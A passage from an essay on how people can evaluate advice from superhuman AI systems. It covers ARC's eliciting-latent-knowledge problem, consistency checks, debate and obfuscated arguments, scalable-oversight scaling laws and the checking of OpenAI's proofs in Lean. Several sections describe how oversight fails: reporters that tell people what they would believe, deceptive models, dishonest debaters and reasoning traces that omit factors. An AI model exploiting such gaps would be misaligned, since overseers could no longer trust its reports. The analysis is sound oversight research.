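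The cause of the improvement is also unclear. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have simply learned to look for strange moves. They had ruled out this sort of explanation for the student program by training it on random positions for comparison. The grandmaster study had no such comparison, though a second group studying unrelated AlphaZero games could have provided one.

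Nobody explained the concepts to the grandmasters in words, and nobody could have done so with much confidence. The researchers describe one only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that their descriptions may miss a lot. The study therefore shows that very strong players can probably pick up some of a superhuman program's ideas from examples. It provides little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had discarded nearly all the candidate concepts before any grandmaster saw them.

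### What people have learned from other superhuman systems

Go players have had longer to learn from programs far stronger than they are. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A player rated 3,900 should score about one point in 1,600 games against it. Even so, people have learned from such programs. *Computers and chess masters* describes research in which the quality of Go players' decisions stayed roughly level until a strong free program appeared in early 2017, then improved by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved more. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, which is good evidence that the programs caused the others' improvement.

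It is harder to say what professional Go players learned from AI. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another, using professional games from 1980 to 2026. Professionals now leave more of these fights unresolved at once, much as the strongest programs do. This change began after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat a top professional, when Go programs were still far weaker than the best players, so AI probably did not start it, despite the paper's title. People also make more mistakes as the fights accumulate, while the programs apparently do not, which suggests that a stronger player's style is easier to adopt than the judgment that makes it work.

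Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran a larger experiment, with 1,155 people. Participants chose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links later. People tend to avoid losses, and only one of the 600 who worked in groups without machines discovered this strategy. In fifteen other groups, three of the eight members of the first generation were programs that had found the strategy in a few minutes of training. Members of later generations chose which member of the previous generation to copy, without being told which were programs.

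In nine of these fifteen groups, some people in every later generation used the strategy, long after the programs had gone. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the players also mentioned accepting losses in their written descriptions of their approach, so many of them understood what they were doing. The experiment shows that a strategy can be very hard for people to find even though anyone can understand it from a one-sentence explanation. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this strategy with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can but has not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

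All these people learned mainly by watching. Language models can also explain themselves in conversation, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) predicts that this will help people learn faster from superhuman systems. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should work out what its user already understands and teach her accordingly. They think this could help people learn superhuman concepts, but warn that it relies on the model's cooperation and so is less suited to high-stakes cases where the model may be deceptive.

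### Universality

An explanation can be easy to follow and still be false or leave out the consideration that mattered. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tried to define what an overseer would need to avoid being misled by such explanations from a more capable agent. In 2019, he called an overseer universal if she knows everything relevant that the agent knows, for any agent she might have to oversee.

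Suppose the ministry's staff think there is a 10 per cent chance that farms will conceal outbreaks under the new plan, while the system puts it at 80 per cent. If learning the system's figure would lead them to change their own, the system knows something they don't. An overseer has caught up with the agent when, for every relevant question q and any probability b that the agent might give to it,

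P(q is true, given that the agent's probability is b) = P(q is true),

where P is the overseer's own probability after she has examined the agent. Hearing the agent's opinion would then add nothing. This doesn't conflict with Vinge's principle, since the overseer has the agent's completed calculations in front of her and can use AI assistants to study them. The definition remains partly informal because there is no general rule for reading beliefs off a computation, and Christiano wanted it to hold for every reasonable way of doing so.

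Christiano hoped that a person could come close to universality by dividing a hard question into easier ones and giving these to AI assistants, which could divide them further. But some knowledge doesn't seem to divide this way. AlphaZero's estimate of a position comes from a network trained over millions of games, and there may be no argument in small steps that leads to the same estimate. If there is none, an overseer who trusts only what she can reach by such arguments would lack some of the knowledge in the network.

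### Eliciting latent knowledge

The alternative is to get the agent to report what it knows. In the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano and his ARC colleagues Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to train an AI system to do this truthfully when its concepts may not match ours. Their main example is a vault containing a diamond.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the doors, locks and robot arms. Its predictor, a neural network, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The system then picks a sequence after which the diamond is still visible on camera. Some of these sequences stop a thief. In others, the thief takes the diamond but leaves a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of it. The owners see the same video either way. To predict the video in the second case, though, the predictor may well have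 had to infer that the thief would take the diamond, and the owners want it to report this.

They might add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train it on cases where they can be sure of the answer. If they have 10,000 of these, the reporter could learn to get them all right in at least two ways. It might find where the predictor represents the diamond and translate that into a yes or no, which would make it what ARC calls a direct translator. Or it might be a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

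The direct translator and the human simulator would both score 10,000 out of 10,000, because the people watching were right in every training case. When the thief leaves a screen in front of the camera, the direct translator will answer no and the human simulator will answer yes. The owners need the reporter most in such a case, but they can't tell from the training which kind they have. The human simulator is the main counterexample to the simple approach, and the report shows that versions of it also defeat many improvements to that approach.

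If the owners hire experts with AI assistants to check harder cases, the reporter can learn to simulate the experts, and it will then give the wrong answer when a trick fools them too. The owners could instead favour simpler reporters, because simulating a person's reasoning is complicated. That works if the predictor has something like our concept of a diamond, which a simple translator could look up. But the predictor might represent the vault in terms so unlike ours that specifying which of its states count as "the diamond is there" is more complicated than simulating a person. In that case, favouring simpler reporters would select for one that simulates a person.

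*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from the program's network, although it had never seen a human game. This suggests that capable systems often develop concepts close enough to ours to translate. But the researchers could test only for concepts they already had. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people lacked and had trouble describing what they found.

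ARC asked for solutions in early 2022 and paid $274,000 in prizes, mostly for partial ideas and new approaches. No entry solved the general problem, and it remains open. ARC's researchers then turned to the related task of detecting when a prediction looks good for an unusual reason. If the diamond normally appears on camera because it is in the vault, it should be possible to flag a case where it appears for some other reason, even if nobody can say what that reason is. Other researchers have trained language models to give false answers in certain contexts, and have often recovered the true answers from the models' activations. They test their methods on questions whose answers they know, so success is encouraging but doesn't show that the methods would work when nobody knows the answers.

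### Aligning humans with ants

Eliciting latent knowledge assumes that people can at least ask the right question. The computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers agents so far beyond us that we might not be able to ask it. He can't give an example of an option that no human could conceive of, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs from the humans' point of view. He defines serving the ants as doing what they want in terms of the ants' own concepts, and assumes that their minds don't change.

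In the first memoir, humans build bridges and spear anteaters, but they have never studied disease, so they do not know what to do when the ants start dying. In the second, the humans are given more freedom, which makes things worse. They have come to enjoy killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the ants. The ants have no concept of a farm and could not understand what was happening even if someone told them.

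Conitzer then considers several restrictions on the humans. If they can study disease but must act only in the old ways, they identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it. If they may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. If they may act on their theories, but only in ways the ants would recognise, they lead infected ants away from the colony. They aren't allowed to develop a fungicide, though, and many colonies collapse.

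In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except change the anthill. They fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to protecting it, although the ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different anthills. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and ends up sending some of them off at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want in that case. The same doubt applies whenever someone extrapolates a being's wishes beyond what it can understand.

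He concludes that none of these arrangements is completely satisfactory, because either the ants' concepts limit the help they get or the humans act in ways the ants can't assess. He acknowledges that his list may be incomplete and that people might settle for less help than they could get.

The comparison with ants understates people's ability to learn. An ant can't ask what killed its neighbours or be taught about infection, but a minister who has never heard of a fungicide can learn what it does in a few minutes. Limiting an AI system to actions that people recognise would sacrifice less than the fifth memoir suggests, because people can learn to recognise more. Conitzer accepts that people still have much to learn but doubts that everything important is within their reach, citing their trouble with quantum physics. If Vlerick and Boudry are right, that evidence is weaker than it looks,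 since physicists can represent the theory well enough to use it.

Questions can also help someone who would not understand the full explanation. Suppose the ants could ask whether humans had brought a particular anteater to the colony. A truthful yes would tell them that something was wrong, even though they would not know what a farm was. Similarly, the vault's owners need to know only whether the diamond is there, and can leave the details of the theft to the predictor.

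The comparison holds better where people don't know what to ask. Ants with no idea of infection would never ask about spores, and the ministry's staff may not know which question would expose the flaw in the plan. They could ask the system to volunteer whatever they would want to know, but they would then depend on its honesty and its judgment of what matters to them. With a language model, they can also read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Evidence up to 2026 suggests that this reasoning is useful but can omit considerations that affected the answer.

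The minister could refuse any plan whose reasons her staff can't follow. That would protect her from some disasters like the anteater farms, but she would also reject some plans that would have saved lives. In the fifth memoir, for example, the humans had to do without a fungicide.

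## Judging quality from records, consistency and checkable arguments

A minister who can't follow the reasons for a system's plan may still have evidence about whether the plan is good. She can look at how the system's earlier advice turned out without seeing any of its reasoning. Her staff can question the system in several ways and look for contradictions in its answers, or ask it for an argument they can check, even if they could never have produced it.

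### Records

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no time to become an expert herself, and she has no opinions about the subject that she would trust, so she can't check the experts' answers against her own beliefs as a scientist can with a colleague's. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence she might have: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, their qualifications and ratings, their interests and biases, and their past results.

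Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because only an expert can assess most of their premises. The novice may still learn something from watching two experts, Smith and Jones, debate. If Smith answers all of Jones's points and Jones answers few of Smith's, Smith probably knows more. But Goldman warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

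Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose that each expert is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true, and that the novice starts at even odds on some hypothesis H. When expert X endorses H, her odds rise to 4 to 1. If expert Y then endorses it too, she should multiply her odds by

P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is false).

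If Y worked independently, this ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Her odds become 16 to 1, and her probability rises from 0.80 to about 0.94. If Y always copies X, both probabilities are 1, and she should stay at 0.80. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds nothing even if he follows X only some of the time, as long as he is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. The ministry would therefore learn little more by asking a hundred copies of the same system than by asking one. Systems from different companies could also share mistakes, because their developers train them on much the same text.

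Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of studies with drug-company sponsors. A novice who knows who paid for a study has a reason to discount it, even if she can't find a flaw in it.

Goldman thought an expert's past results might be a novice's best evidence, even though someone who knows nothing about a subject seems unable to tell which past answers were right. He replied that a question may be beyond a novice at one time and easy for her at another. When he was writing, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. A novice who sees someone make many such predictions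 correctly can infer that he has special knowledge, even if she has no idea how he makes them.

Success is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers. Someone who guesses on ten yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. A doctor who picks at random from 10,000 medicines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the only one that works, so even a single success can be strong evidence of skill. Experts with good records can also vouch for others, such as people they have trained.

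The ministry has to wait a long time for results. If it takes three years to learn whether a plan works, the developers will probably have replaced the system before anyone can judge its first plan, and an old system's record is weaker evidence about its successor. Developers and outside testers therefore rely on tasks with quick results, which they can give to each new system.

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, runs well-known tests of this kind. It gives a system tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays human specialists to do most of the same tasks to measure how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which this chance is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, and the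 system usually finishes much faster.

The method works only if there are enough tasks that the system fails. Once a system completes almost all of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than most of the tasks, so the estimate depends mainly on the shape of the curve. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer. In March it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20 per cent but affected older systems less. METR (2026) warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as systems mastered the tasks. In May it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the notice was still there in August.

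METR could write longer tasks, but a 1,000-hour task would take a specialist about six months, and one such task would show little. Testers have the most trouble measuring the most capable systems, whose decisions people are also least able to assess in other ways.

Even a reliable measurement may not apply to the ministry's problem. METR (2026) found that horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. METR also says its tasks are cleaner than real work because they have clear instructions and a computer can score the results. In follow-up work, systems did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole.

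The forum post *Evaluating expertise* argues that examining how experts reach their decisions, rather than only their past accuracy, gives a better idea of how far their skill extends beyond the cases already tested. The minister lacks this information when her staff can't follow the system's reasons.

### Consistency

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to find some of a model's mistakes without waiting to see how its decisions turn out or understanding the reasons for them. The assessor asks the model several related questions and checks whether the answers obey a rule she can understand. If they don't, at least one is wrong.

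Suppose the ministry's system gives a 0.6 chance that resistant infections will fall by at least a fifth within three years, and a 0.7 chance that they will fall by at least a quarter. Any fall of at least a quarter is also a fall of at least a fifth, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The staff can work out today how much this contradiction will worsen the system's Brier score, where lower is better. The table compares the combined score of the two forecasts with the combined score for giving 0.65 for both.

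| What happens to infections | Score for 0.6 and 0.7 | Score for 0.65 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| They fall by a quarter or more | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| They fall by at least a fifth but less than a quarter | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| They fall by less than a fifth, or rise | 0.850 | 0.845 |

The system's forecasts score worse in every case. Someone who knows nothing about bacteria could therefore improve them, though not by much.

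Fluri and his colleagues tried the method on chess positions, forecasts of future events and legal judgments, and found contradictions in all three. A chess program gave opposing evaluations to equivalent boards. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, predicted that sports records would get better and then worse again, which is impossible because a record stands until someone beats it. A model acting as a judge refused a defendant bail but granted it after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record. AI systems have improved so much since then that these examples are poor evidence of how often current ones contradict themselves, but the method doesn't depend on the system being tested.

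Passing consistency checks does not show that a system is right. The sabotaged Deep Blue that tries to lose would prefer terrible moves but still pass, because it would give equivalent positions the same score. A health adviser that consistently underestimated how often farms conceal outbreaks could also pass, because its forecasts would agree with one another. Training a system to pass these checks may make it more likely to be consistently wrong, since it can remove a contradiction by changing the correct answer.

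Failing the checks doesn't show that a system is worse than people either, since even a superhuman program can have weaknesses. A contradiction also doesn't show which answer to correct. The forecast of 0.7 might have come from careful analysis and the 0.6 from a mistake.

Some of the rules are less certain than others. A fall of a quarter logically includes a fall of a fifth. The rule that an extra felony shouldn't help a defendant get bail is very plausible, but it depends on a view about what bail is for. If a much more capable agent breaks that kind of rule, the rule may be wrong. The ministry could look for rules that are closer to logical certainty. For instance, it could swap the names of two regions throughout its data and see whether the system's recommendations swap as well. If they don't, something other than the data about infections must be affecting the plan.

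### Checkable arguments

People can often check an answer they would have struggled to find. Someone who wants to factorise 8,051 might divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. If someone else tells her that 8,051 is 83 × 97, she needs only one multiplication to be sure. For a number several hundred digits long, the multiplication is still easy for a computer, but finding the factors may be beyond any existing computer. She can accept the right answer from a system far more capable than she is, or one she has no reason to trust, because she can check it.

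The reasons for a health policy are rarely short. AI researchers hope a method called debate will help people judge long arguments. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them after looking at only a small part of the dispute.

Suppose one system, the proposer, claims that 1,024 hospitals had 61,440 resistant infections between them last year. Another system, the challenger, disputes this. The judge has time to check the records of only one hospital. She asks the proposer to divide the hospitals into two groups of 512 and give a total for each. The two totals must add up to 61,440, so if the original claim is false, at least one of them is false too. The challenger picks a group whose total it disputes, and the proposer divides that group again. After ten rounds, the disputed group is a single hospital, and the judge checks its records.

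If the original total was false, a challenger that knows the true figures can always lead the judge to a hospital where the proposer's figure is wrong. If the total was true, an honest proposer can give true figures throughout, leaving the challenger no error to find. The judge settles a question about 1,024 hospitals by checking ten additions and one set of records. With a million hospitals, she would need only about twenty rounds.

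The challenger must be able to tell which part of the proposer's answer is wrong, and sometimes it can't. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with a dispute about whether a number is prime. Suppose the proposer falsely claims that a very long number is prime. The proposer divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and states for each range that it contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, 999 of these statements are true and one is false.

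The challenger may know that the number isn't prime without knowing any of its factors. For example, the challenger could divide 2 to the power of 8,050 by 8,051 and find a remainder of 2,274. By Fermat's little theorem, the remainder would be 1 if 8,051 were prime. But the remainder doesn't reveal the factors 83 and 97. With a much longer number, the challenger would have to pick one of the 1,000 ranges at random, and would usually fail to refute the proposer's false claim.

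In this example, the challenger could show the judge the remainder. In other cases it may have no such evidence. An AI system might recognise from long training that a policy will fail, much as AlphaZero's network recognises a bad position, but still be unable to find the false step in a long argument for the policy. The judge can't side with the challenger whenever it says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about a sound argument.

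In prover-estimator debate, the challenger estimates the probability that each statement is true instead of choosing a false one. In the example, it could give each range a probability of 0.999 of containing no factor. The proposer can't exploit these estimates if it has no better idea than the challenger where the factor is. Together, the estimates imply one false statement in the thousand, so the judge has good reason to doubt that the number is prime, even though nobody has found the factor.

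The proposer may try the same trick again when the debate moves on to one of these statements. If an argument has q parts, the proof of the method limits the resulting error in the challenger's probability to 1/q², which is one in a million for 1,000 parts. Even errors this small could change the conclusion, so the method has to assume that the right answer has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its steps. It also assumes that the challenger has computing power comparable to the proposer's. A long chain of reasoning in which every step has to hold may not be stable, and it is unclear how often the reasons for a real policy would be stable.

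A theorem about ideal debaters also doesn't show how well a weaker overseer would do in practice. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this with AI models of different abilities in four games between an overseer and a stronger opponent. They gave each model Elo scores for its play and related these to its general ability. A model's score in a game rises linearly with its general ability between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold it plays very badly, and above the upper one it stops improving.

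They then used these relationships to calculate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 Elo points ahead of its overseer in general ability.

| Game | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding hidden enemies in a group) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A chess player that much weaker than their opponent would score about 9 per cent, so the last two games give the overseer little advantage. Debate helps much more, though it still fails almost half the time, and all four rates fall further when the system is stronger. The calculations also cover a chain of overseers, in which people trust one model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each step safer but require more steps, any of which can fail. If each of four steps succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the chain would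 succeed only 66 per cent of the time.

Engels and his colleagues knew which player was supposed to win each game, but the ministry wouldn't know whether its overseer had succeeded, and it would have to act on plans that the overseer had wrongly approved. A judge who can't check the last step of an argument has to go by how convincing it sounds, so Goldman's warning about polished debaters applies. Training can make this worse if developers reward a system whenever a judge accepts its argument, because they then reward convincing mistakes as well as sound reasoning.

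### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

In mathematics, a computer can verify every step of a proof if people or AI systems write it in a programming language such as Lean. Translating a proof into such a language is called formalising it. Someone who understands what a theorem means can then accept it without following the proof or trusting whoever wrote it. Several releases by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, show how much difference this makes.

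In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts' comments led OpenAI to think at least five were probably right, but that one it had been confident about was wrong. For a later set of ten results, published in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

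OpenAI was less careful on 6 October, when it released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. Many had Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, some to repair proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the wrong sign, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, credits outside experts.

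Lean would have rejected a proof containing that mistake, but only about 42 per cent of the collection's main results have Lean proofs, so most have not had this check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been checked in Lean.

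The collection is also a poor record for judging the model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell what kinds of problem the model is good at.

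Formalising all the proofs would be a large job. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes an earlier proof by an OpenAI model that ran to 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from a deep result the proof relied on. Models can now do more of this work themselves. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, was published in September. According to OpenAI figures reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it.

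A Lean check can also mislead people who don't know what it covers. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a false proof. The theorem concerns the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof wrongly factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When x is 0, for example, this gives −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked ChatGPT to turn their argument into Lean, and it quietly replaced the false factorisation with the correct one. Lean accepted the result, so the theorem is true, but the written proof remained wrong.

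Bastounis and his colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes solution. According to the paper, for example, four extra derivatives of a function are enough to control a certain quantity, but the closest result in the Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. They claim that the Lean version doesn't verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

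Bastounis and his colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical writing into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. As with Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works for every text, but people can still compare a particular paper with its translation. Someone who just wants to know whether the theorem is true only has to check that the statement and its definitions mean the same in both versions, and can let Lean check the proof.

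Someone who checks an argument may not understand much more afterwards. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thought it could help his field after serious rewriting.

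Bad writing also makes correct work look wrong. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking OpenAI's already released GPT-5.6 Sol about the results. Its answer called at least one of the best-known ones "a serious hallucination". Sol is weaker than the model that produced the results, but its confident tone doesn't help decide which of the two was mistaken. OpenAI had also been confident about the February proof that turned out to be wrong. How convincing a proof seems is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it is correct.

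Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, mathematicians have to rely on the company's record and the committee's judgment, like Goldman's novice.

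### Decisions about values and the distant future

A health ministry can't ask for a Lean proof that its plan is right, because nobody has defined exactly what would make it right. But it can still check parts of the plan by testing the system's forecasts for the first year, recalculating the costs, and having another system look for mistakes in the estimates of how farms will respond.

Suppose these parts are all sound. The system predicts that the plan will save 4,000 lives over the next ten years but raise the chance that a last-resort antibiotic will be useless in sixty years. The minister won't be in office to see whether the sixty-year forecast was right. Goldman's astronomer won't be there to check his prediction of an eclipse in 2130 either, but people have good reason to believe him because the same laws of motion have predicted many past eclipses. Resistance in sixty years will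 depend on drugs that nobody has invented yet and on how future governments use them. A system that is good at forecasting infections one year ahead may be little better than the ministry's staff at forecasting them sixty years ahead.

The minister must also decide how many lives saved now would justify the risk to patients in sixty years. Waiting won't settle this question, because people could know everything that followed from the plan and still disagree about whether it was worth it.

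Consistency checks apply to these judgments too. If the system gives less weight to a future patient's life than to a present patient's in this plan, but weighs them equally in its advice on vaccines, her staff can ask it to explain the difference. But a system that always gave future patients too little weight would pass. A debate might separate the forecasts from the question of value and show the minister exactly what she has to decide. But she can't settle that question by looking up hospital records, so she has to rely on her own sense of what present people owe to future ones. The system may have thought about this for longer and better than she has. If it disagrees with her, she can't tell from its answer whether it has noticed something she missed or has the wrong values.

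## Scoring forecasts against the verdict of a later, more capable judge

The minister and her system may disagree about what people owe to future patients, and no later event will show which of them was right. A more capable judge might be able to settle the question later, and forecasters could try to predict the judge's conclusion today. Gooen proposed in a forum post that AGI could serve as this judge.

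### Gooen's proposal

The organisers choose questions that are too hard or too expensive to settle now, such as whether the ministry's plan was the best one available given what people knew in 2026. Forecasters answer them in a tournament or in a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose value depends on the answer. The organisers specify how capable AI must become before anyone settles the questions, and they may set a deadline, for which Gooen suggested thirty years. If AI reaches the threshold in time, an AGI judges each question, or people judge it with an AGI's help. The organisers then score the forecasts and pay the prizes. If AI doesn't reach the threshold in time, the questions lapse.

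Gooen expected a later, more capable judge's verdicts to be cheaper than today's and possibly much more accurate. Much of the cost of running a forecasting tournament comes from specifying how to settle each question and settling it. During the 2018 football World Cup, for example, a new prediction market had a question on whether England would defeat Croatia that didn't specify whether a win in extra time would count. Organisers normally write pages of rules to prevent disputes over such details. A capable enough judge might work out what the people who wrote the question meant.

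A prediction market needs an event to settle it, but Gooen's judge could also rule on questions that no event will settle. If the ministry adopts one plan and rejects another, nobody will observe what the rejected plan would have done, but the judge could still assess both. This addresses the objection of one reader, who couldn't see what the proposal added to an ordinary prediction market with a distant closing date.

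Gooen himself had several doubts. He expected many people to find the idea counterintuitive. He put the chance that legal contracts would survive the arrival of AGI for a significant time at more than 20 per cent, which allows a large chance that they would not, and he did not know what values or beliefs those in authority would have by then. He still thought it worth trying on a small scale, and he also suggested asking forecasters whether it would be obvious by 2025 that the idea was terrible.

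In 2025 Gooen returned to the idea in the comments on another of his posts, *6 Potential Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, which argues that developers could build AI systems whose strategic advice people would have good reason to trust. A reader wanted a way to check that such advice was reasonable. Gooen suggested that an AI system or a person recommend a strategy today, and that in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator rate its strength on a numerical scale. Forecasting systems would predict that rating now. Instead of fixing a date, people could wait until they had an AI system they trusted to do the rating.

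The minister could use this version sooner. If forecasters expected the rotation plan to be rated 59 out of 100 and a simpler plan 48, she would have a reason to prefer the rotation plan years before anyone knew the actual ratings.

### Forecasting the verdict of someone smarter

The most basic objection in the comments was that forecasters would have to predict what someone smarter than themselves would say. By Vinge's principle, they can't do this reliably, but a good forecast doesn't require them to.

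Suppose the judge's verdict J is the probability, after it has considered everything, that the plan was a good one. A forecaster reports p and receives a penalty of (p − J)², which is the Brier score with the verdict in place of the outcome. She doesn't know J, but she can work out her expected penalty:

E[(p − J)²] = (p − E[J])² + Var(J),

where E[J] is the average of the possible verdicts, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and Var(J) measures how widely they are spread around that average. (To derive this, write p − J as (p − E[J]) + (E[J] − J) and square it. The cross term averages out to zero.) Her report affects only the first term, so she does best by reporting E[J].

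Suppose a forecaster thinks the judge is equally likely to say 0.9 or 0.3. Her best forecast is the average, 0.6, even though she knows the judge won't say that. Its expected squared-error penalty is 0.09, compared with 0.18 for forecasting 0.9 or 0.3.

The same holds for ratings. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the evaluator will give the plan 90, a 50 per cent chance of 60 and a 20 per cent chance of 10, she should forecast 59.

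She still needs to know how likely the various verdicts are, which may seem no easier than the original task. It becomes easier if she defers to the judge, meaning that she would adopt its verdict as her own view if she heard it. Write A for the claim that the plan was good. Then, for every possible verdict j,

P(A, given that J = j) = j.

If she averages both sides over the verdicts she thinks possible, the left side becomes P(A), her present credence (her degree of belief) that the plan was good, and the right side becomes E[J], the verdict she expects on average. The two must therefore be equal. If her credence were 0.6 but she expected the judge's verdict to average 0.8, she would expect to learn that she had been too pessimistic, and she should raise her credence now.

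A forecaster who defers to the judge can therefore give her own answer to the judge's question. She doesn't have to imitate its reasoning or guess what considerations it will discover. Vingean uncertainty about the judge increases her expected penalty, but it doesn't change her best report.

Studying the plan still lowers her expected penalty. Suppose that after studying it she will put the probability that the plan is good at either 0.8 or 0.4. If she arrives at 0.8, she should expect the judge to say 0.9 with probability 5/6 and 0.3 with probability 1/6. Her expected penalty then falls from 0.09 to 0.05, and it falls by the same amount if she arrives at 0.4.

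A judge that gives probabilities could even make forecasters easier to compare. Suppose one forecaster says 0.7 on a long series of questions, another says 0.6, and 0.7 is right. If each question has a yes-or-no outcome, luck affects the scores so much that the better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. If the judge instead gives probabilities that average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 16 questions are enough. Its probabilities might stay that close together if the question asks what chance of success people should have assigned to the plan, given the evidence they had at the time. If the question asks whether the plan actually succeeded, luck would affect the scores again.

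### When to defer

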